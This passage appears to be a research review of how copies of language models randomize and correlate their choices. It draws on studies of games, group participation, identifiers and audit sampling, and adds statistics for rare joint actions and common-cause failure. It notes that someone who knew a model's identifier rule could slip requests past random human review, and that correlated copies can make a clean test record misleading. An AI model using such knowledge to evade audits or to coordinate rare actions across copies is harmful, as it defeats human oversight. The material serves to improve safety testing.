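| Model | Chose the 1% letter, no tool | Chose the 1% letter, with tool | Average error, no tool | Average error, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 3.3% | 16.80 | 2.13 |
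| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0.8% | 18.65 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0.8% | 15.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 1.0% | 17.63 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0% | 1.0% | 18.37 | 1.37 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 18.74 | 1.04 |

Without the tool, four of the six models chose the more likely letter every time the probabilities were unequal. The other two occasionally chose the less likely letter, Luna in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. With the tool, the errors were close to what perfect randomizing would produce by chance in samples of this size, which is about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others. Haiku's relatively high 3.3% represents only 4 of 120 replies.

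The models often wrote about randomizing without doing it. Foster searched their reasoning for phrases stating the result of an imaginary draw, such as a die roll, and found them in 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma's. Gemma still never chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal. The policy generates any number that a model makes up while reasoning, so that number can be as predictable as any other token.

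Answering immediately, without reasoning, didn't solve the problem. When told to choose a letter 1% of the time, Qwen chose it in 18% of replies, Nemotron in 56% and Gemma in none. Showing the models their earlier choices didn't solve it either. Over ten decisions with a target of 50%, five models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, and all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. A behavioural strategy requires a fresh random draw for each decision, but here anyone who saw one choice could usually predict the next, even though the totals were right.

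Foster also varied the temperature for immediate answers. In a second task, a game with 216 versions of the prompt, Qwen gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 122 versions at temperature 0.25 and in only 2 at temperature 1.25. Higher temperatures moved the choice frequencies towards one half, whatever the right probability was, so temperature can't replace a calibrated draw. Raising the temperature also had a practical limit, since about 15% of Qwen's replies in the game were unusable at 1.5.

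### Matching pennies and the order of the options

The game was a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. Row wins more by matching and Column by mismatching. Each cell lists Row's prize first. Prizes are in multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000, and k is 2, 4 or 8. No model received real money.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
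| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between its two actions. Column's prizes don't depend on k, so Row should play Top half the time for every k. Column should play Left with probability 1/k, which is just low enough to offset Row's large prize.

When k was 8, all six reasoning models playing as Row chose Top in at least 95% of replies, much like the people who played the game in an earlier study. Foster read a sample of replies in which Gemma, Qwen and Haiku worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. One Gemma reply described the equilibrium as a coin flip, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

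When k was 2, every model playing Row chose Top about half the time in the pooled results, matching the equilibrium, but only because Foster had varied the order of the options. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, which used different letters for the actions and listed Top first in half the versions. As Row, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Qwen did so in 1,432, Nemotron in 1,438, and each commercial model in at least 348 of 360. For any one prompt, the models' choices therefore had almost no randomness.

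Two copies of Gemma that receive the same version of this prompt always choose the same action. If each copy gets a version picked independently at random, they choose the same action about half the time. In both cases, half of all choices are Top, so an evaluator who looks only at that average can't tell the two cases apart.

### Agreement between separate requests

Foster calculated an agreement rate, the share of pairs of replies to the same prompt that give the same action. If each copy independently chooses an action with probability p, the rate is p² + (1 − p)². Row's rate should be 50% in equilibrium. The table shows Row's results when k was 8.

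| Model | Agreement, no tool | Agreement, with tool | Decisions that used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90% | 52% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 52% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 66% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99% | 61% | 55% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 50% | 92% |

The tool made copies disagree about as often as they should, but only for models that used it. Gemma drew a number in nearly every decision when k was 2, but almost stopped once the larger prize made Top attractive. Without the tool, an opponent that had studied half of a model's replies exploited their predictability to earn 16% to 56% more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. With the tool, the opponent gained 4% to 14% against Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron, and Foster found no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

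Copies can agree often without sharing a random signal. If two copies independently choose Top with 99% probability, they agree 98% of the time. Foster compared all pairs of replies to a prompt, so the agreement rate measures how concentrated a model's choices are, not whether two particular requests shared a seed.

The tool could supply either shared or private randomness. Foster's software generated a separate number for each draw. If it had sent the same number to every copy, each copy would still have chosen the 1% letter about 1% of the time, but most copies would have chosen it together. The exceptions would have been the few copies that reversed the usual rule and chose the letter when the number was near 1 instead of near 0.

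## Shared inputs and shared habits that correlate copies

Copies with separate random draws can still act together if they respond to a common signal in their inputs, such as a changing record number, or share a habit of favouring the same action every time. Experiments published in 2026 measured both effects in language models.

### Identifiers as a common signal

Ezaki and colleagues used a task in which a fraction q of a group should participate. Each agent decides whether to participate, without communicating or seeing the others' choices. If a fraction f of the group participates, the group's loss is (f − q)². The prompt includes this goal but no instruction to choose randomly. In most conditions it also contains an "agent_id", an irrelevant random 128-bit number written as 32 hexadecimal digits.

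If four agents each participate independently with probability 1/3, all four make the same choice in 21% of groups, and the average loss at q = 1/3 is 0.056. If they all follow one common signal, each still participates a third of the time, but the average loss is

(2/3) × (0 − 1/3)² + (1/3) × (1 − 1/3)² = 0.222

which is four times as high. The group would do better if nobody ever participated, for a loss of 0.111.

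Ezaki and colleagues first checked whether single agents used either of two rules. Under the threshold rule, an agent participates if its identifier falls in the lowest fraction q of the range of possible values. At q = 1/3, an agent whose hexadecimal identifier begins with 38 (about 22% of the way up the range) participates, and one whose identifier begins with b4 (about 70%) stays out. Under the remainder rule, an agent participates if its identifier is divisible by 1/q, which is 3 when q = 1/3. With random identifiers, either rule gives the right average participation rate.

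A rule's score is how often a model participated when the rule called for it minus how often it participated when the rule didn't, so a model that always follows the rule scores 1 and one that ignores it scores 0. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the threshold rule, with scores from 0.62 to 0.80. GPT-5.4 mini followed the remainder rule more loosely (0.32), and GPT-6 Luna mixed the two. Claude Sonnet 5 used remainders mainly when q was 1/3. Sol, Luna and Claude followed neither rule with reasoning turned off, so the dependence seems to arise during reasoning.

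When a threshold-following model saw the same identifier twice, it made the same choice 78% to 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for independent draws. Sol and the Gemini models, which come from different companies, also agreed with each other on 91% to 95% of identifiers. Mixing models from several developers therefore might not make a group's choices independent, though nobody has tested mixed groups on this task.

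### Groups of four

The researchers then formed groups of four agents at q = 1/3, with 64 groups for each model and condition. Every agent was a separate request to the model.

| What the agents saw | Sol: participation | Sol: unanimous groups | Sol: loss | Gemini 3.8: participation | Gemini 3.8: unanimous groups | Gemini 3.8: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | 24% | 39% | 0.067 | 0% | 100% | 0.111 |
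| A separate random identifier each | 36% | 13% | 0.041 | 30% | 20% | 0.047 |
| A separate random number each | 33% | 20% | 0.051 | 33% | 20% | 0.051 |
| One shared random identifier | 36% | 91% | 0.211 | 32% | 88% | 0.192 |
| Separate identifiers with a common timestamp | 95% | 78% | 0.385 | 93% | 73% | 0.368 |
| Numbers 1 to 4 | 57% | 0% | 0.075 | 22% | 31% | 0.043 |

A shared identifier left the participation rate close to one third but made about 90% of groups unanimous. Independent agents with the same participation rates would have been unanimous in 19% of Sol's groups and 22% of Gemini's. The losses were close to the 0.222 expected from a perfect common signal. Luna, which follows its rules less consistently, was unanimous in only 33% of its groups.

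Timestamped identifiers caused a different failure. The standard format UUIDv7 begins with the time of creation and ends with random digits, so four identifiers created in the same millisecond differ but have the same leading digits. In 2026 those digits put every such identifier about 1/157 of the way up the range, far below one third, so almost everyone participates under the threshold rule.

Ezaki and colleagues separated the two failures by splitting the average loss into three parts. If pᵢ is the participation rate of the agent in position i and p̄ is the average of the four rates, then

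loss = (p̄ − q)² + [sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/16 + 2 × [sum over pairs of their covariance]/16

With a shared identifier, covariance contributed 0.153 of Sol's 0.211, and the first term, which measures bias in the average rate, contributed almost nothing. With timestamped identifiers, bias contributed 0.375 of 0.385, and covariance was about zero. The timestamped groups were unanimous 78% of the time only because nearly every agent participated. Four independent agents that each participated 95% of the time would be unanimous about 81% of the time.

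The numbers 1 to 4 worked as labels. Sol participated in 92% of groups as agent 1, 2% as agent 2, 100% as agent 3 and 34% as agent 4, so no group was unanimous. Its average participation rate was too high, but its loss was only about a third of what it was with a shared identifier.

An input can correlate copies even if it doesn't look like a number. When the prompt and an irrelevant subject line were in Japanese, Sol's choice depended on features of the subject line, such as whether its length was divisible by 3. In a follow-up run with new subject lines, these features changed the participation rate by 43 percentage points. The effect was near zero when the prompt and subject line were in English.

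### Different labels and instructions

The name of the field affected how much the models relied on it. Renaming "agent_id" to "record_id" lowered the score for the threshold rule from 0.84 to 0.38 for Sol and from 0.94 to 0.25 for Gemini. A shared record identifier still made 59% of Sol's groups unanimous, compared with 19% expected from independent agents. Gemini mostly stopped participating. When agents had both their own agent identifier and a shared record identifier, they used their own, and the loss stayed near its level with separate identifiers.

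Another version of the prompt told each agent to participate with probability 1/3, "at random and independently of the other agents". This reduced the correlation but didn't remove it. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% expected from independent agents with the same participation rates. Without any identifier, Sol participated 3% of the time and Gemini never did. The instruction called for a random choice but provided nothing to base it on, and Foster's models, described earlier, also tended to choose the more likely option in that situation.

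When each agent did receive its own random number, it used the number correctly. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna participated exactly when the number was below 1/3, even though the prompt didn't tell them what the number was for.

### Choosing 1% of requests for review

In a second task, each agent processed one customer request under a policy of sending a random sample of about 1% of requests to human review. When the requests had no identifiers, four models selected none of 384 requests for review.

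Sol selected nine of 1,008 requests carrying ordinary random identifiers, or 0.89%, a rate consistent with a well-run audit. Five of the nine were among the six requests whose identifiers lay in the lowest 1% of the range, and the other four were among 13 requests whose last few digits were unusually low. Sol selected none of the remaining 989. On 1,008 new requests, it selected 17 of the 18 whose identifiers lay in the lowest 1% and none of the other 990. The other three models selected too few requests in the first batch: Luna four, Claude two and Gemini none.

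A sender who knew Sol's rule and could choose or resubmit identifiers could avoid review. The researchers didn't run this task in groups, but two copies of Sol that read the same identifiers and followed this rule would select almost exactly the same requests.

Supplied draws worked here too. When each request included an unexplained field called "random_draw", the four models followed it in 383 of 384 answers and ignored the identifier. Renaming the field "nonce" made no difference. In a test with 1,008 uniform draws, each model selected all six requests whose draws were below 1%, and together the models selected only five others. Six requests are a small sample for judging how reliably models handle rare events. All four models stopped selecting requests when they were told not to use any field of the request and were given no draw.

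### Failed predictions and untested conditions

Ezaki and colleagues fixed 89 predictions before collecting data, and 21 of them failed. The threshold rule was much weaker than they expected at q = 1/2. They also predicted that Sol and Gemini would select too many requests with hyphenated timestamped identifiers for review, but each model selected none of 48. They had noticed an apparent rule about low final digits in the first batch of requests, but it did not hold for new ones.

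A forecast outside the 89 was far off. If the agents had treated the labels 1 to 4 as tiny 128-bit numbers, nearly all of them would have participated, and the loss would have been about 0.37 for Sol and 0.34 for Gemini. The actual losses were 0.075 and 0.043.

These failures show that the feature of an identifier a model uses can change with the format. The finding that a shared identifier correlates choices is better supported, because Sol and Gemini gave the same result in two separate runs. But the groups never had more than four members, and each study used only one or a few wordings of its prompt. The researchers also didn't combine the record label with the instruction to randomize, or test agents that have tools and a history of earlier work.

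### A common habit without a signal

Gemini's groups without identifiers were unanimous every time, although nothing in their prompts could act as a random signal. Many of Gemini's reasoning summaries from an earlier run included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would make identical choices. On that assumption, it is better if nobody participates than if everybody does, so every copy stayed out.

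In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured such habits more broadly. They asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States to name something in each of twelve categories, such as a city, a colour or a letter. One group of people only had to give a valid answer, a second earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, and a third earned one for giving a different answer from their partner's. The models received the same instructions but no money. Each model answered every question 50 times, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

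| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

Copies were better than people at matching and worse at differing. When trying to differ, copies agreed about as often as if each had picked at random from four answers, while people agreed as often as if each had picked from nearly 30.

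When the models tried to differ, their written reasoning usually identified a sensible approach, choosing something obscure, but they found the same things obscure. They chose the letter Q in about a third of answers and September in 30%. When they tried to match, 79% of their answers to the question about numbers were 1, compared with 6% when they had nothing to gain from matching. A habit can therefore depend on the goal in the prompt and still be shared by all copies that receive that prompt.

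Individual models varied widely around these averages. When the goal was to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as when they tried to match. Models that reason before answering were generally better at differing.

Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The lowest temperature raised agreement for all three goals. The highest lowered it, but not by a statistically significant amount. A higher temperature therefore tends to help copies differ and make matching harder. At both extremes, people were still better than the models at differing and worse at matching.

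The models could think of many possible answers. In another test, each model listed up to 100 valid answers and then had to choose one at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, less than half the rate for copies that simply tried to differ. If both had chosen uniformly from the same full list, they would have agreed about 2% of the time. When one copy chose from its list and the other simply tried to differ, they agreed 4% of the time. Part of that improvement comes from the different instructions, which distinguish the copies as labels do.

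Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised agreement by an average of 1.7 percentage points when copies tried to match and lowered it by 2.0 when they tried to differ, and neither change was statistically significant. Giving the models the backgrounds of real participants, such as a 31-year-old teacher, made their answers more like people's, but the models still differed less often than people did.

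### Habits in newer models

Ballestero and colleagues collected their data in November 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models they tested. *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, 2026) found similar habits in four newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Every decision was a separate request with no memory of earlier ones. In the two experiments below, the program also reshuffled the names of the options each time, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain their results.

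In one experiment, each agent on a grid takes one of three roles and should avoid matching the role of any of its six neighbours. Wang put agents in a position where keeping their role caused one conflict and switching would cause two or three. Across 992 requests, none of the four models switched. Keeping the role is the best choice for one agent considered alone, but a grid of agents that all do this can get stuck.

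Wang then offered a die that chose among the roles with weights the model specified. Claude Opus 5.5 used it to leave the position in 21 of 96 requests, while the other three models almost never did. When Wang asked for a reason in a separate test, Claude explained that the neighbour with the same role was in the same situation, so the conflict would remain if both stayed. On a grid of 81 agents, Claude eventually removed every conflict from both starting arrangements, while the other models got stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts.

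In a second experiment, agents moved in opposite directions along three lanes. Two agents that met head-on could block each other by making the same move. When a blocked agent's surroundings were unchanged in the next round, GPT-6.2 Astra changed its answer about one time in twenty, and Claude about half the time. When the two agents could see different surroundings, Astra's agents got past each other in about a fifth of encounters without the die and about half with it. The die slowed Claude's traffic because Claude's answers already varied enough. Wang ran each traffic condition only once per starting arrangement, with twelve agents, so these are observations on small systems.

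### Games between copies

A shared habit might matter less when copies can study a table of payoffs than when they simply name a city. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had independent copies of 13 models play one-shot games without communicating. They told each copy that the other players were running the same model. Each copy reported a probability for every action, and they calculated the expected payoff from those probabilities, so the main results don't depend on whether a model can choose at random.

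Each game was scored from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 set at the payoff in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In two-player games where copies gain by cooperating on the same action, most models scored above 0. Two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two such games. But when the players had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B and several other small open-weight models scored below −0.5. A model that knew its partner was a copy could expect them to think alike, but it could not use this to decide which of them should take which action.

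The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that requires different actions. Identical copies with identical inputs can't score that high through private randomness alone, because in a plain game of this kind even the best probabilities they can share only reach the baseline score of 0. The copies may have told themselves apart by their roles as Player 1 and Player 2, but Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the small models' failures to the lack of a player index that could break the tie, so the source of Luna's success is unclear.

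Larger groups did worse than pairs. In games between two teams of two or three agents with two possible actions, eight of the eleven open models scored below the baseline in three of the six games. With three actions, nearly all of the models did so in nearly every game. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in these games, fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in the game that rewards the teams for making similar choices. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent must consider many more combinations of choices in a team than with one partner. The team games also had different rules from the two-player games. The researchers left out the two commercial models because of the cost, so the decline may be limited to small models.

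A role in the prompt helps only if the copies use it to divide the work. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a Qwen model collect eight balls in ten steps. In one version, a copy could take a ball only if the other copy chose a different one. At temperature 0, the copies never finished this version, even when one was the Leader and the other the Follower. They kept choosing the same ball because the roles didn't determine which copy should take which ball.

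Higher temperatures separated the copies some of the time. But two copies that draw from the same distribution over eight balls choose the same one at least 1/8 of the time. Even if they adjust the distribution perfectly as the balls disappear, their chance of clearing the table in four steps without a collision is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27

A higher temperature also made the copies worse at a version in which both had to choose the same ball. Yuan and colleagues got better results with a prompt that asked each copy to work out a division of labour from the scene and then take the part that matched its role. At a fixed temperature and across three scenarios, teams with this prompt succeeded in 99.3% of episodes that required different choices, compared with 40.7% for teams with a standard prompt. In episodes that required the same choice, the success rates were 100% and 96.7%.

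Copies can also wrongly assume that they share a habit. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. The first player can pay to reveal the animal or signal for free with a light, but the rules don't link the light to either animal. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat and, when guessing, took the light to mean a cat, so it did well with copies of itself. GPT-5.2 initially paid to reveal the animal about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical instance, it paid only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on whichever animal it saw, so the light conveyed nothing.

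### Telling a signal from a habit

The shared identifier in the participation task could correlate the copies only if they read it similarly. Without reasoning, Sol ignored its own identifier, so sharing one would presumably have had little effect.

Changing the inputs separates a common signal from a common habit, at least when the habit doesn't depend on the identifier.

| Change | Copies with a common signal | Copies with a common habit |
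|---|---|---|
| Fresh random seeds, same inputs | Still agree | Still agree |
| A new shared identifier on each trial | Agree, but on an action that varies | Agree on the same action |
| A separate identifier for each copy | Agree only as often as chance predicts | Still agree |

Fresh seeds change neither result. When Ezaki and colleagues resent their group prompts, Sol and Gemini repeated 91% to 96% of their earlier choices, compared with the 54% to 57% expected from independent draws. Separate identifiers, however, reduced the share of unanimous groups from 91% to 13% for Sol and from 88% to 20% for Gemini. With no identifier, Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from independent agents. Wang's models, by contrast, kept choosing the same role when the names changed.

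Giving each copy a separate random number can reduce the correlation caused by both a shared signal and a shared habit, if the model uses the number. The models in Ezaki's study did so even without instructions, but most of the models in Wang's study did not use the die where it would have helped.

A signal that changes slowly is easy to mistake for a habit. Ezaki and colleagues gave single agents timestamped identifiers from 2016, 2026 and 2036, with targets between 1/220 and 1/120. Sol participated 95% of the time when the date put the identifier below the target and 0.5% of the time when it didn't. Identifiers from 2026 are below a target of 1/145, so nearly all copies tested that year would participate, whatever their seeds and however many new identifiers the tester created. Because the timestamps increase, new identifiers will pass 1/145 of the range in about 2031, and nearly all copies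 that still followed the same rule would then stop participating.

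## Calculating and measuring rare joint actions

Copies often fall between full independence and perfect agreement, and a correlation coefficient describes where. In the identifier study by Ezaki and colleagues, one shared identifier made about 90% of groups unanimous for two models but only a third of groups for another. When an action is rare, even a small correlation can account for nearly all the times two copies take it together.

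### From correlation to joint probability

Write 1 when a copy acts and 0 when it doesn't. If each copy acts with probability p, each of these numbers has variance p(1 − p). The correlation r is their covariance divided by that variance:

r = [P(both act) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranging gives the joint probability:

P(both act) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Private draws have r = 0 and a common signal has r = 1. If p is 1% and r is 0.1, the joint probability is 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0099 = 0.00109. Both copies then act in an average of 10.9 out of 10,000 trials, compared with 1 for independent copies. Dividing the joint probability by p gives the chance that copy 2 acts when copy 1 has acted, p + r(1 − p), which is 10.9% here instead of 1%.

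A given correlation matters more when the action is rarer. The table shows the probability that both copies act, divided by what that probability would be if the copies were independent.

| Probability p | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.99 | 10.9 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 101 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between two copies nearly doubles the rate at which both take a 1% action, though the same correlation would be negligible for coin flips. Negative correlation has no comparable effect, because it can only reduce the joint rate from 1 in 10,000, its value under independence, to zero. If the copies have different probabilities p and q, the joint probability is pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where r is the correlation and can't reach 1.

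The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often larger groups act together. Suppose that in a tenth of trials all copies follow one shared 1% draw, and in the rest each copy makes its own 1% draw. Then p is 1%, r is 0.1, and ten copies all act about once in 1,000 trials. Suppose instead that copies act only on tempting inputs, which make up 9.2% of all inputs, and that each copy draws privately and acts on these with probability 10.9%. A tester who has studied only pairs can't distinguish this case from the first, because p and r are the same, but ten copies now all act only about once in 46 billion trials.

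### A thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 copies each take an action with probability 0.1% in every round of work. They take an average of one action per round, however correlated their choices are.

| In one round | Private draws | Common signal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of actions | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one action | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of exactly one action | 37% | 0 |
| Chance that all 1,000 copies act | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.1% |
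| Variance of the number of actions | 0.999 | 999 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 31.6 |

The variance for N copies is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances:

N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of 0.001 doubles the variance, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it about 101 times as large.

With private draws, the first incident comes after 1.6 rounds on average, and it involves one copy 58% of the time and two copies 29% of the time. The developers can study it and correct the policy while nearly all the other copies are still behaving well. With a common signal, the first incident comes after 1,000 rounds on average and involves every copy, so the developers have no smaller incident to learn from first.

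A record with no actions is weak evidence of safety if the copies might share a random signal. If 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of acting in a round, they would complete ten rounds without an action 99% of the time with a common signal, but only about once in 22,000 attempts with private draws. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 independent observations without an action. Three rounds are enough if the copies draw privately. With a common signal, each round counts as only one observation, so the developer needs about 3,000 rounds.

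For correlations in between, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, use a standard formula from survey statistics for the equivalent number of independent copies:

N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

If r is 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 10. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of AI judges whose errors are positively correlated.

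### Common-cause failure

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. If two generators each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, but one bad maintenance procedure can disable both. Reliability engineers call the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause a common-cause failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) explains that such a failure also needs a coupling factor, which exposes several components to the cause, such as a common design, staff or surroundings. Copies of one policy have an especially strong coupling factor because they run the same weights.

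The simplest way to calculate the risk is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable the whole group, while the rest are independent. For N components that each fail with a small probability p,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]^N

If p is 1% and β is 0.1, two components both fail about 10.8 times in 10,000, nearly the same as with a correlation of 0.1. With either three or ten components, all of them fail about 10 times in 10,000, because the term βp doesn't depend on N. Further backups therefore add almost no protection. But the model overstates the chance that every component fails if shared causes usually disable only part of a group.

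The alpha-factor model avoids this by counting how many components fail in each event. α₂, for example, is the share of failure events in which exactly two components fail. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an α₂ of 1.07% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start. In a group of two pumps, that means about 2.1% of each pump's failures are shared, because each double event counts as a failure of both. If each pump failed once in 1,000 attempts, both would fail about 22 times as often as independence predicts. The value of α₂ depends on the cause, and is 3.5% for environmental causes, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for design faults.

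Even these estimates are based on few events. The NRC's database contains 164 common-cause failures from 1997–2001 but only 13 from 2017–2020, two of them complete failures of a group. Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will get harder as the data become sparser.

After one component fails, NRC analysts estimate the probability that the same cause could have disabled the others, and they don't lower that estimate if the others later pass a test. Suppose poor control of procedures leaves one valve with a wrongly set switch. The second valve's switch may be set correctly, but the same poor control could have led someone to install that valve's packing wrongly. Similarly, if one AI copy misbehaves, blocking the prompt that triggered the misbehavior may leave other triggers for the same tendency.

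Plant operators have often disputed this approach. Ma and colleagues report the industry's objection that the calculation includes causes that played no part in the observed failure. They also describe a version that separates the causes, but it has to pool data from dissimilar equipment. The NRC accepts that its method can overestimate or underestimate risk. AI developers have an advantage because they can run copies thousands of times and measure the dependence directly.

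### How to measure dependence

A tester can start by giving pairs of copies matched inputs and running them on many tasks. From the records, the tester counts how often each copy acts and how often both do, then uses the formula for r to calculate the correlation. However, a positive r doesn't prove that the copies share a random signal, because some inputs may make every copy more likely to act.

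Suppose each copy acts with probability 10% on a tenth of inputs and never acts on the rest. With private draws, both copies act on 0.1% of all trials, ten times as often as their average rate of 1% suggests. *PACE* gives a way to separate the effect of inputs from other dependence, which it applies to correct answers but which works equally well for actions. Let S be the share of trials in which two copies in the same run both act. Let D be the corresponding share for two copies that get the same input in different runs. Then

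correlation due to inputs = (D − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

correlation within an input = (S − D) / (p − D)

In the example, S and D are both 0.001, so the inputs produce a correlation of 0.09 and the correlation within an input is zero. If S were 0.002 instead, the correlation within an input would be 0.11, which would suggest that copies in the same run share something that changes between runs.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a large gap between these two kinds of correlation. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models asked to estimate quantities to roughly the nearest power of ten. Over all questions, the errors of two draws from one model had a typical correlation of 0.906. For a given question and run, the correlation between the remaining errors was between −0.010 and 0.032, about what independent draws produce. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%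 compared with a single answer, because all 30 contained the same mistake.

After finding a correlation within inputs, the tester looks for its source by changing seeds, identifiers and surrounding context one at a time. If giving each copy a separate identifier removes the correlation, the common signal was in the prompt, as in the participation task. If separate seeds remove it, the signal was in the sampler. If neither does, the source may be something else in the context, such as the date, earlier messages or a line of the instructions. Each change can alter how often the copies act, so the tester has to recalculate the independent rate every time.

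An overlooked difference between runs can look like coordination. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, some models received different versions of the prompt in different runs. When the researchers controlled for the question but not the run, one model's errors had a correlation of up to 0.65, even though its copies had sampled independently.

The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Much of the excess agreement disappeared once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, the method counted shared mistakes as evidence that questions were hard, and the correlations fell to the level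 of noise. The correlations reappeared when they added more varied models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as the result of independent answers.

The right baseline for copies of one policy depends on the purpose of the test. A tester looking for a hidden random signal should remove the effect of inputs. A developer who wants to know whether a second copy will catch the first one's mistakes should keep that effect, because a weakness shared by both copies stops the second from catching those mistakes even if every draw is private.

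### How many trials are enough

Suppose p is 1%, the tester knows this, and each pair of copies gets a fresh signal. The table shows roughly how many pairs the tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting each correlation, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Correlation r | Joint actions per 10,000 pairs | Pairs needed | Joint actions that count as detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 160 | 1 or more |
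| 0.1 | 10.9 | 2,750 | 2 or more |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 91,000 | 15 or more |

A perfect common signal is easy to detect, but detecting a correlation that only doubles the joint rate takes tens of thousands of pairs. If the tester can replay the same signal, they can avoid nearly half the runs by running copy 2 only when copy 1 has acted. In the middle row, copy 2 would then run about 28 times instead of 2,750.

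Adding copies to each trial doesn't make a shared draw trigger action more often. If the copies follow a shared 1% draw in a tenth of trials, that draw makes them all act in about one trial in 1,000. A tester with ten copies would recognize the event immediately but would still need about 1,600 trials for an 80% chance of seeing it. Ezaki and colleagues accounted for this limit in one of their checks by shuffling whole identifiers, each with all its answers, because answers that share an identifier aren't separate observations.

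Finding no joint actions doesn't establish independence. If each copy takes the action 1% of the time and 1,000 pairs contain no joint actions, the true joint rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which allows a correlation of 0.29. Even 10,000 pairs without a joint action allow a correlation of 0.02, which would triple the joint rate expected under independence.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

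Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often three copies of a model all make the same error. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. In their version, each player follows one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Four Claude models and GPT-5.4-mini read the opening rounds of 250 games and had to work out each player's convention. Beaumaster and Schrater sampled each model four separate times per game.

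With the Claude models, three copies were all wrong about a player 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With GPT-5.4-mini, they were all wrong 3.5 times as often. Most of the excess came from some players being harder to read than others. A statistical model based only on each player's difficulty and each AI model's accuracy predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate.

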